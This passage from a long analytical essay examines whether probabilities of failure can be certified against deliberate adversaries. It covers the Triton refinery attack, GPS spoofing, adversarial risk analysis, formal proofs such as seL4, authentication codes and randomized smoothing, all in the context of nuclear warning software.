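Aviation regulators also treat accidents and deliberate acts separately. The limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a safety assessment that includes external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but American and European guidance excludes sabotage from the term "external event". Manufacturers assess deliberate electronic interference in a separate process, known as airworthiness security, in which they weigh the severity of a successful attack against the strength of the defences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this a general requirement for new designs of large aircraft from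 January 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had been setting such conditions one aircraft type at a time, proposed a general rule in August 2024.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malware on safety controllers at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers were meant to shut down equipment when conditions became dangerous. Independent assessors had certified that type of controller for safety functions up to SIL 3, which allows at most one failure in every 1,000 times the function is needed.

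The malware, known as Triton or Trisis, could read and change the controllers' programs. Schneider found that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' built-in software. A physical key switch that could have blocked the changes had also been left in the position that allowed programming.

In March 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian government research institute that the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2020 over the Triton malware. The department alleges that the attackers designed Triton to disable the safety system while the refinery appeared to run normally. According to the indictment, the malware instead caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

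The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that the attackers were discovered after the program code failed a check between the controllers' redundant processors, which put the controllers into a safe state. Engineers include such redundancy mainly to catch random hardware faults, but here it also caught a mistake by the attackers. It would have offered much less protection against malware that altered every processor consistently.

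The certified figure remained formally true throughout the attack, because the SIL 3 limit concerns random hardware failures and the attack did not make the hardware less reliable. But if Triton had worked as intended, the controllers could have failed to respond every time a dangerous condition arose. The probability of failure on demand would then have been close to 1, although the certified limit was one in 1,000.

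### False navigation signals

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. In September 2023, airline crews flying near Iraq and Iran began reporting that their satellite-navigation receivers showed the aircraft far from its true position. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Six countries around the Baltic later reported that interference affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, a figure that also includes jamming, which blocks signals instead of faking them.

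Spoofing has caused false alarms in the equipment that warns crews of high ground ahead. This equipment compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If false signals place the aircraft near a mountain, it can issue a pull-up warning while the aircraft is cruising safely at high altitude. The FAA, in a January 2024 safety alert, and EASA have both warned airlines about this. Repeated false alarms may lead crews to ignore the equipment or switch part of it off, which would leave them less protected when there is high ground ahead.

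The reliability figure for satellite navigation shows exactly which assumption spoofing breaks. International standards for most phases of flight allow at most about one undetected, dangerously wrong position in ten million hours. A receiver can meet this limit by using more satellites than it needs and checking that their signals agree. The calculation behind the check assumes that a satellite fault occurs about once in 10,000 hours and that the receiver misses one fault in 1,000, so

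10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Both numbers describe accidental faults, which normally affect one satellite at a time and make it disagree with the others. A spoofer can imitate all the satellites at once and make their signals agree on a false position, so the check detects nothing wrong. As with Triton, the certified figure is still correct for the faults it describes. The terrain-warning equipment may also meet its certified failure rate, because it responds correctly to the false position it receives.

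Much of the spoofing seems to be aimed at drones and missiles in nearby conflicts, not at airliners, so for an airline it is neither an ordinary accident nor an attack on its aircraft. The industry's definition of deliberate electronic interference covers forged data and excludes electromagnetic disturbance. It therefore appears to include spoofing but not jamming, although a crew may encounter both on the same flight.

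### Hazards between two analyses

Critics of separate analyses argue that each team may leave a hazard to the other. William Young and Nancy Leveson made this case in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). They propose starting with the losses that people want to prevent, then working out which actions by the system could lead to them. Analysts then ask whether an accident or an adversary might cause such an action. In the refinery, a single analysis would begin with the controller failing to shut down the plant, and would consider both a broken circuit and altered code as causes.

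A joint analysis can also reveal measures that work against each other. Weaver warns that nuclear weapons' safety features and control procedures could undermine one another if different people manage them without enough coordination. Secrecy makes coordination harder. The Air Force restricts access to its unauthorized launch studies and limits the later assignments of people who have read them, so it has good reason to let few people read them. The safety review group for each weapon system receives the reports on both inadvertent and unauthorized launch, so it can at least compare them.

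Recent rules partly combine safety and security analysis. The Department of Energy requires its staff and contractors to check whether a measure that improves safety, security or control harms one of the others, and to record how they resolved any conflict. In industry, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and refineries, has required a security risk assessment of safety systems since 2016, the year before the Triton attack.

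None of these measures produces a single probability that covers both accidents and attacks. A fault tree can include a branch for an attacker, but the reliability data for the other branches do not provide the probability that this branch needs. A joint analysis can still identify a cause that neither team would have studied alone.

For nuclear warning, one such case is a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm. The Defense Department defines an unauthorized launch as one without a proper order, and an inadvertent launch as one that is accidental or unintentional. A launch in response to a false alarm would be deliberate and the order would be valid, so it seems to fall outside both analyses. The department's separate directive on the safety of nuclear command and control may cover this case, but it is classified.

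## Whether a subjective probability of attack can fill the gap

When reliability data can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack, an assessor could use a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something given their evidence. For example, someone who gives an attack a 10% probability would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the attack happens.

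### Probability as a measure of belief

A probability of attack can describe people's uncertainty about an attacker, just as a failure rate describes their uncertainty about a program and its inputs. Attackers choose what they do and do not act at random, but rejecting a probability of attack for that reason would also rule out failure rates for software, which does not act at random either. Littlewood and colleagues add that subjective probability is no less scientific than probability defined as a long-run frequency.

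A subjective probability of attack is meaningful. The strongest argument for this is that a person can be unsure what a foreign government will do, just as they can be unsure about the weather, and the same mathematics applies to both.

A subjective probability depends on what the person holding it knows, however, and the two sides of an attack know different things. As Littlewood and colleagues describe it, the system's owner might know every input that would cause a breach but not which attacks are coming, while the attacker knows which attacks are coming but not whether they will work. The two will therefore usually give different probabilities to the same breach, even if neither is making a mistake. A planted fault is an extreme case, because the supplier who planted it may be almost certain that it will work while an honest and careful owner considers a breach very unlikely.

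Littlewood and colleagues allow the owner and the attacker to have different versions of the security function R(e), the probability that the system withstands an attack effort e. To correct an owner's overconfidence, they suggest comparing the breaches the owner noticed during a security test with all those that occurred. If friendly attackers reported 20 breaches and the owner had noticed only ten, the owner should suspect that breaches also go unnoticed when the system is in service. This correction is useful only if the test resembles the real threat.

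### Modelling the attacker's choice

An assessor can guess the probability of each attack directly or work it out from what the attacker wants and knows. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a framework for the second method that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how the framework has developed.

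Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In standard versions, all the players know one another's goals and beliefs, or at least share the same probabilities for them. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide such information. Adversarial risk analysis models the problem from the defender's side only. The defender describes the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs with probability distributions, then works out what an attacker with each combination would do.

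In practice, a computer draws a possible attacker at random from those distributions, finds that attacker's best option and repeats the process many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose attack *a* becomes the defender's probability for it, π(*a*). The defender then picks the defence *d* with the highest value of

the sum, over all attacks *a*, of π(*a*) × (expected benefit to the defender of *d* against *a*).

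Suppose an attacker can take route A or route B and will choose the one they think more likely to succeed. The defender does not know the attacker's estimates, but considers any figure from 0 to 60% equally plausible for route A and any figure from 0 to 40% equally plausible for route B. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the attacker chooses A is two-thirds. If the defender then strengthens route A, and the attacker sees this and halves their estimate for it, the probability of an attack on A falls to 37.5% and the probability of an attack on B rises from 33% to 62.5%. An assessor who had written down 33% for route B without modelling the attacker's choice would have no reason to change it.

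Banks and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty. Chance may affect the outcome even if both sides' choices are known. The defender is also unsure about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources. Finally, the defender may not know how the attacker makes decisions, for example whether they look for an equilibrium or follow a simple habit.

An attack is also harder to predict when the attacker reasons about the defender. The defender then has to model the attacker's model of the defender, which may include the attacker's beliefs about the defender's model of the attacker, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, which gives the analyst a reason to stop modeling at that depth. They still find π(*a*) the hardest quantity to obtain and warn that every version of the method takes significant effort.

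The method can handle accidents and attacks together. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models both a physical threat that occurs by chance and a cyberattack that an attacker may choose to launch. This would fill the empty branch in a joint safety and security analysis. But the simulated attackers can choose only from attacks the analyst has listed, so an attack nobody thought of receives a probability of zero. The result also depends on distributions that may have little evidence behind them.

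### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method developed largely for nuclear reactors. The analysts drew an event tree, a diagram in which each step of an attack branches into possible outcomes, and experts gave each branch a probability. The tree had 17 steps, including the choice of target, the choice of agent and attempts to stop the attack. For each path through the tree, the analysts multiplied the probabilities and combined the result with the expected number of deaths.

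A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2008. In the report chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (National Academies Press), the committee objected that probabilities of terrorist decisions "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". In the DHS model, the probability that terrorists would choose a particular agent would not change even if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than anyone had thought. The committee also considered fixed probabilities unsuitable when terrorists can watch American defences and react.

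A later chapter of *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Academies Press) proposes several alternatives. The simplest is to keep the tree but assume that the terrorist picks the most damaging option at each choice. The report advises the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS has corrected its faults.

In its response to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) called the rejection of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism a "philosophical assertion" and said that experts it had polled considered the method at least open to debate. It argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' goals and reasoning into account. DHS said one member of the committee had agreed at a meeting that this was possible.

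DHS also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm. Even the US government, with its elaborate models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which DHS did not have.

Members of the committee made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts assessing the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. The experts would have multiplied small probabilities for the target and the weapon, and the risk would have looked insignificant. The committee members also said that the terrorists did not assign probabilities to their own choices. But the probabilities describe the experts' uncertainty, so it does not matter whether the terrorists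 used any. One scenario among thousands can reasonably have a small probability even if an attack of some kind is likely, as long as the experts also consider the total probability across all scenarios.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, then defended the method in a journal. Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS, and Ezell had helped to poll its experts. As Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote them, they calculated risk as

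(probability of attack) × (probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs) × (consequence of success).

Ezell and colleagues held that all such probabilities depend on the assessor's current knowledge, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. They recognised that terrorists may adapt to defences and described game theory as a useful tool. Neither side denied that attackers think, but they disagreed about whether experts can allow for this when they state a probability or whether the analyst has to model the attacker's decision explicitly.

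DHS wanted the number to help it decide which agents deserved the most attention. For that purpose, a model that assumes a perfect attacker could divert money to attacks that no terrorist group could carry out. The committee acknowledged that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk. The DHS objection is weaker for nuclear warning, because a state that can build long-range missiles has far more expertise than a terrorist group and may understand warning systems well from running its own.

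### When attackers respond to the estimate

Brown (a member of the Council's committee) and Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues with examples in which stating or acting on a probability of attack changes it.

In a simple example with invented numbers, an attacker can take one of two routes, and the defender can guard only one. An attack always fails on a guarded route and always succeeds on an unguarded one. An assessor estimates a 90% chance that the attacker will take the first route and a 10% chance that they will take the second, so the defender guards the first. By this estimate, an attack has a 10% chance of success. But an attacker who learns of the published estimate, or just sees the guard, will take the second route, which raises the chance of success to nearly 100%.

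The assessor might have been reasonable before the defender acted. Publishing a new estimate of 100% for the second route would not help, because the defender would then move the guard and the attacker would return to the first route. A storm forecast does not have this problem because it does not affect the storm.

Brown and Cox also describe the opposite effect. An attacker who does not know which attack is best might trust the defender's analysis and choose the attack ranked most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then appear accurate, even one the defender produced with a random number generator.

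In the two-route case, the defender can do better by tossing a fair coin each day to decide which route to guard. An attacker who cannot see the result succeeds half the time on either route, even if they know about the coin. This 50% is more robust than the assessor's 10% because it does not depend on predicting the attacker. It holds only if there is no third route and the attacker does not find out where the guard is.

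Secrecy does not remove the problem, because attackers can also do research of their own. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut that number to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. On the defender's information the attacker should choose B, so it seems best to defend heavily against B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

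| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker prefers A if both plans would work. The probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 40% or 30% depending on the row, although the defender has the same information in each. Brown and Cox therefore advise defenders to consider every probability that the attacker's possible knowledge could produce, and to choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means defending against both plans.

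These examples show that an assessor cannot safely base a probability of attack on the defender's information alone and then treat it as fixed. They do not rule out subjective probability in general, because a careful analyst could include the attacker's research in an adversarial risk analysis.

### Securing the nuclear weapons complex

The US Congress asked the National Academies whether risk-based methods could help protect nuclear weapons and materials. The resulting National Research Council committee published a short version of its conclusions as *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011), which advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design this security "at this time".

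The committee's main reason was that there was "no comprehensive analytical basis" for defining the strategies an adversary might use or their probabilities of success. More precise risk figures would therefore not significantly improve security planning. The committee did not suggest that such figures would be meaningless, and its phrase "at this time" leaves open that a better basis might appear.

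The committee still wanted the Department of Energy to use some of the method's tools. It recommended studying how the parts of a security system depend on one another and inventing a wider range of attack scenarios from the adversary's point of view. It also advised sites to keep track of what information an adversary could obtain. These steps can reveal weaknesses without an estimate of how probable an attack is. The committee wanted the department's reports to Congress to concentrate on how it was managing risk instead of on the size of the risk.

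The committee, whose full report is exempt from public release, dealt mostly with guards, barriers and other physical protection, and considered computer security only where it affected them. Its advice therefore does not apply directly to warning software, but the gap it identified is at least as large there. Guards can practice against mock intruders at a real site, but no rehearsal can include the real sensors and leaders of a country under nuclear attack.

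### Frequencies, beliefs and claims that others can check

A probability of attack can be a measured frequency, a belief that guides a decision, or a claim that a certifier can check. An adversary affects each differently.

A measured frequency still describes the past accurately, but it can be a poor guide to the future once defences change. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack.

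| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B succeeds about twice as often as plan A for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. In the totals, however, plan A appears four times as dangerous because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes skilled attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed than before. The defender cannot predict this effect from the totals, even though they are accurate.

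A subjective probability of attack can still be useful for decisions if its holder revises it when the defences or the attacker's options change. Governments have to divide limited security budgets, and officials who refuse to state any probabilities will still act on unstated ones. If officials state their probabilities, colleagues can at least question them and check whether a different figure would change the decision.

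Certification requires more, because the certifier has to check the number against evidence that other people would also accept. Subjective probabilities can meet this requirement for accidents. Suppose one assessor initially expects a program to fail on one demand in ten, and another expects one in 1,000. They treat these opinions as if they came from 10 and 1,000 earlier tests, respectively. After 10,000 representative demands without a failure, their estimates are about one in 10,000 and one in 11,000. The shared evidence has narrowed the difference between them from a factor of 100 to about 10%.

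Nothing comparable leads two assessors to agree if they disagree about how likely a deliberate attack on warning software is. One might find a long period without a known attack reassuring, while the other might suspect that an attacker is waiting, and more time without a known attack would not resolve their disagreement.

A certifier might instead check how well an assessor has predicted other events. But Brown and Cox, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, conclude that experts who forecast the actions of nations and political leaders do slightly worse than random guessing. Even an excellent record would come from predicting events more common than an attack on nuclear warning software.

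*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 on methods for calculating security in numbers. It found that the validity of most methods was still unclear, because researchers had rarely tested them against data from systems in use. A certifier can check that an assessor has used such a method correctly, but this does not show that the resulting probability is right. A subjective probability of attack can therefore help an owner choose defences, but it cannot replace a tested failure rate in certification.

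### Deterrence

Officials might accept that an attack would succeed but argue that deterrence would keep anyone from trying. Reliability engineers have no equivalent argument, because threats have no effect on whether a part wears out. Brown and Cox regard deterrence as an important part of security, and the Council's 2011 committee recommended an overall deterrence strategy for the nuclear weapons complex.

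The probability of a successful attack in a given year, assuming at most one attempt, is

P(attack) × P(success, given an attack).

Deterrence lowers the chance that someone attacks, but not the chance that an attack succeeds. Two systems can have the same annual risk for different reasons. Any attack on the first would succeed, but there is only a one in 1,000 chance each year that anyone tries. The second is attacked once a year, and each attack has a one in 1,000 chance of success.

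The chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds can also affect each other. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If that chance varied evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, an attack on a randomly chosen day would succeed half the time. An attacker who waited for a day with at least a 90% chance would succeed about 95% of the time. A newly discovered flaw can raise both chances, because it makes an attack more likely to work and therefore more tempting.

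Deterrence can also fail quickly. If a crisis made an attack certain, the first system's risk of failure would rise from one in 1,000 to certainty, while the second's would stay at one in 1,000. An official who knew only the combined figure could not tell which system they had.

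## Which claims against an adversary can be certified

A certifier can rely on a claim about attacks only if the claim stays true whatever the adversary does. A failure rate does not stay true, because it depends on an operational profile that the adversary can replace. A proof that covers every reachable input does stay true, and so does a probability that comes only from random numbers the defender keeps secret. A conditional claim such as "no failure if the attacker cannot alter the hardware" also stays true, but someone then has to prevent the attacker from altering the hardware.

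### Proofs that cover every input

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do. They then prove that the program's code meets the specification for every input in a stated set, and software called a proof checker confirms each step. If the specification forbids every dangerous output, no input in the set belongs to the failure region, so P(worst) is 0 for an adversary who can send only inputs from that set. The proof also rules out a planted fault whose trigger is in the set, even if only its author knows the trigger.

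A well-known example is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers proved that the code of the verified versions does exactly what the specification requires. For some processors, they also proved that a program running on the kernel cannot read or change another program's data without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed the security proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

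The seL4 project's website reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs did not cover. By the 3/n bound, 15 years without a failure on one computer would support only the claim that it fails at most about once every five years. The proof supports a much stronger claim, and the clean record is mainly a check on the proof's assumptions.

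Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs built from the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that each program would end normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testers could never try them all.

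A program that ends normally can still give a wrong answer. A picture decoder, for example, could satisfy Anthropic's property and display the wrong picture. Likewise, a warning program that is running normally could raise a false alarm or miss an attack. A proof of this kind would therefore not rule out either error, although it would rule out an intruder using malformed data to crash the program or corrupt its memory.

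### What a proof leaves out

Faults can remain in the code around the verified part. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program, lean-zip, and proved much of it correct in the proof language Lean. They proved, for example, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes more than 105 million test runs that found no memory errors in the program's own code.

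But a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program crash, because the agents had proved nothing about the part that reads headers. The compression theorem didn't rule out this crash because it covers only files that the program itself compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand. The tests also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that is assumed correct in every Lean proof.

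seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what those proofs take for granted. The developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct on Arm processors, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Their secrecy proof does not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. They consider the list an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. Adversaries can read the list too, and it shows them where to start.

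The specification may also be wrong, and the proof checker cannot detect this because it only compares the program with the specification. Anthropic's researchers faced this problem with an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, which they proved correct against a formal description of the language. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both their interpreter and the standard one, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were known edge cases. The proof covers every input, but the evidence that the formal description matches Python comes from random tests, and an adversary can choose inputs that the tests missed.

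Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their employer sells verification, but other work supports the point. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and the proof checker cannot establish whether the specifications state the right requirements or the description matches the real processor.

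### A program that may have no faults

Since a proof can rest on a mistake, an assessor might give a probability that a program has no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby use such a probability for systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A does the full job and is too complex to be faultless. Channel B only brings the system to a safe state and is simple enough that it might be perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their main result:

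P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

Engineers cannot normally multiply two programs' failure probabilities in this way, because an input that is hard for one program may also be hard for the other, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Littlewood and Rushby can multiply their probabilities because whether B has a fault does not change from one demand to the next. They also assume, conservatively, that if B has any fault, it fails whenever A does.

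The assessor's estimates for the two channels can still be wrong for the same reason, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) = C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The middle column below uses an example value of C based on a limit the British nuclear industry sets on such claims. The last column applies the same formula to an adversary who knows an input that makes A fail.

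| | Accidents | Adversary who can make A fail |
|---|---|---|
| P(A fails) | 0.001 | 1 |
| P(B is imperfect) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| P(system fails) | 0.000011 | 0.00101 |

The attack makes the result about 90 times worse but does not raise it to 1. The figure for B still holds because it describes the program, not the stream of inputs. C may not hold, since an adversary could look for a cause that defeats both channels.

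A program with no faults never fails, whatever the inputs, so its failure rate and P(worst) are both 0. The only other program for which accidents and attacks have the same probability of causing failure is one that fails on every input. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines a perfect program as one that never fails in a specific operating environment. A program could meet that definition for ordinary use and still fail on an input that only an adversary would send. For security, the assessor therefore has to define perfection over all reachable inputs.

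Zhao also distinguishes two probabilities of perfection. One is a property of a population, such as the share of perfect programs among those developed in a certain way. The other is an assessor's confidence that one program is perfect. An honest developer's good record can support either, but it is poor evidence against a planted fault. A proof is better evidence because other people can check it, although the assessor must still judge its specification and assumptions.

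Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* applies the method to deadlines, which warning software also has to meet. Engineers can run a task many times and record the longest time it takes, but a rarer input might take longer. They can also calculate an upper limit from the code and a model of the processor. Burns and Littlewood measure times for channel A and calculate limits for channel B, which is simpler and contains only the critical tasks. If the model is right, B never misses a deadline, but one wrong figure in the processor's manual could make the limit too low.

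### Randomness that belongs to the defender

A probability can hold against every strategy if the defender supplies the randomness. An authentication code is a good example. Suppose a sensor and a command center share two secret numbers, a and b, drawn at random from a set of 2¹²⁸ numbers that has its own rules for addition and multiplication. The sensor sends a message m, written as a number from the same set, together with a 128-bit tag

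t = a × m + b.

The command center calculates the tag for itself and rejects the message if the two differ. An adversary who intercepts m and t and wants to substitute another message, m′, needs the tag

t′ = t + a × (m′ − m).

For each possible a, exactly one b fits the intercepted pair, so the adversary learns nothing about a from the pair. Each possible a gives a different t′, so any guess at t′ is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸, regardless of the adversary's strategy or computing power. A million guesses a second for a century would have about a one in 10²³ chance of success.

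The sensor has to use new secret numbers for each message. Most practical systems instead use a cipher to protect many messages with one short key, so their security also depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can break the cipher efficiently. The probability of a successful forgery grows roughly in proportion to the message's length but remains tiny.

The randomness behind a failure rate comes from the environment, which an adversary can replace with chosen inputs. The authentication code relies instead on the randomness of a and b, which the adversary does not choose. To certify it, the certifier checks a short proof and how the system generates its random numbers and keeps them secret, rather than observing billions of hours of operation.

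The random numbers have to be secret when the adversary acts. Random pivots did not stop McIlroy's attack on quicksort, because his program could respond to them. A stronglink's signal, which is usually unclassified, gives no protection against a person who can send it. A supplier who controls the random number generator could predict a and b.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the defender's randomness to protect a learned classifier from adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. They run the classifier on all the copies and take the most common answer. Suppose it answers "panda" for a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the most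 common answer remains "panda" after any change to the picture whose total length is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof compares the noisy copies of the original picture with those of the altered one. If the change is small relative to σ, the two sets overlap heavily, so the adversary can change the answer on only a limited share of copies. The worst case is a flat boundary between "panda" and the other answers, at right angles to the change. In that case, a change of length d lowers the share of "panda" answers from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

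This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues use for the distance to the nearest error, with an error rate of μ = 1 − p. It gives a distance within which an ordinary classifier probably has an error, but for a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, it gives a distance within which the vote cannot change.

The computer cannot run every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. If 100,000 copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. The adversary cannot raise the remaining 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading, because the defender draws the noise after the picture arrives. Reducing that chance to one in a billion lowers R only to about 3.5σ. Such a figure is easy to reach here because the computer can draw as much noise as it needs, whereas establishing it for an aircraft's flight software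 would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of pictures against every change shorter than 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical picture, alters each value by about a third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. The RobustBench attacks on ImageNet can alter each value by up to four levels, so their changes can be about 12 times longer.

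Researchers have often compared smoothed classifiers by the average value of R. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. They also found that training methods that raised the average made classifiers less robust on hard pictures. An adversary would choose the hard pictures, so a certifier should ask what share of inputs have a guarantee at a stated distance. The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, so if the classifier mislabels the original picture, smoothing may certify the wrong label.

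### Conditional claims

The proofs and probabilities above all have conditions. seL4's developers assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and an authentication code works only while its key is secret. An engineer can include such a condition in the claim: "no program can read another's data if the attacker has not altered the hardware". The risk then has two parts:

P(failure) ≤ P(the condition is broken) + P(failure, given that the condition holds).

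Suppose the second part is 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempted forgery, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone has stolen the key. The total risk could then be about one in 1,000, and a longer tag would not noticeably reduce it. The owner would do better to spend money on protecting the key. Estimating the chance of theft requires a judgement about people, so it has the same difficulties as any subjective probability of attack.

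Some conditions are much easier to check than others. At the refinery in the Triton attack, a useful claim would have been "nobody can reprogram this controller over the network while the key switch is in the run position". An inspector who looked at the switch every day could have noticed that it was in the wrong position. It is harder to check that a secret key is still secret, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

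One condition often depends on another. A key is secret only if the device that stores it is secure, which depends on the device's maker, the people who deliver it and the staff who maintain it. Engineers can reduce the number of people they rely on, for instance by generating the key inside the device so that nobody has to carry it there, but they cannot reduce it to zero. A certificate based on a condition is therefore valid only as long as somebody keeps checking the condition.

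### Claims about warning software

Engineers could prove useful facts about the ordinary software around a warning classifier. For example, they might prove that every track the false-track filter receives reaches the operator's screen, even if the filter marks it as probably not a missile. Then no input could make the filter hide a real missile, however wrong its score, although an operator could still ignore the marked track. If the filter discards tracks instead, a comparable proof would need a specification of which tracks are safe to discard.

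An authentication tag can show that data came from a particular sensor and were not altered on the way, but it detects only changes made after it is added. If NORAD had tagged its messages before they reached the chip that failed in June 1980, the command posts could have automatically rejected the ones the chip altered. Tags added after the chip would have matched the false numbers. In 1979, the simulated attack was already in NORAD's computers, so tagging their output would not have exposed it.

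An authentication code also cannot guarantee that a message arrives. An adversary who wants the warning system to miss an attack might block messages instead of forging them, or repeat an old message from a quiet day. Defenders can number their messages and send them at fixed intervals, so that a gap or a repeat is obvious. Defenders who see a gap know that something is wrong with the link, but not whether missiles are on their way.

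Authentication does not cover anything that happens before the sensor takes its measurement. A satellite can tag its record of a bright source of heat, but the tag cannot show that the heat came from a missile. If an adversary produced a similar signal, the satellite would record it accurately and the tag would still be valid.

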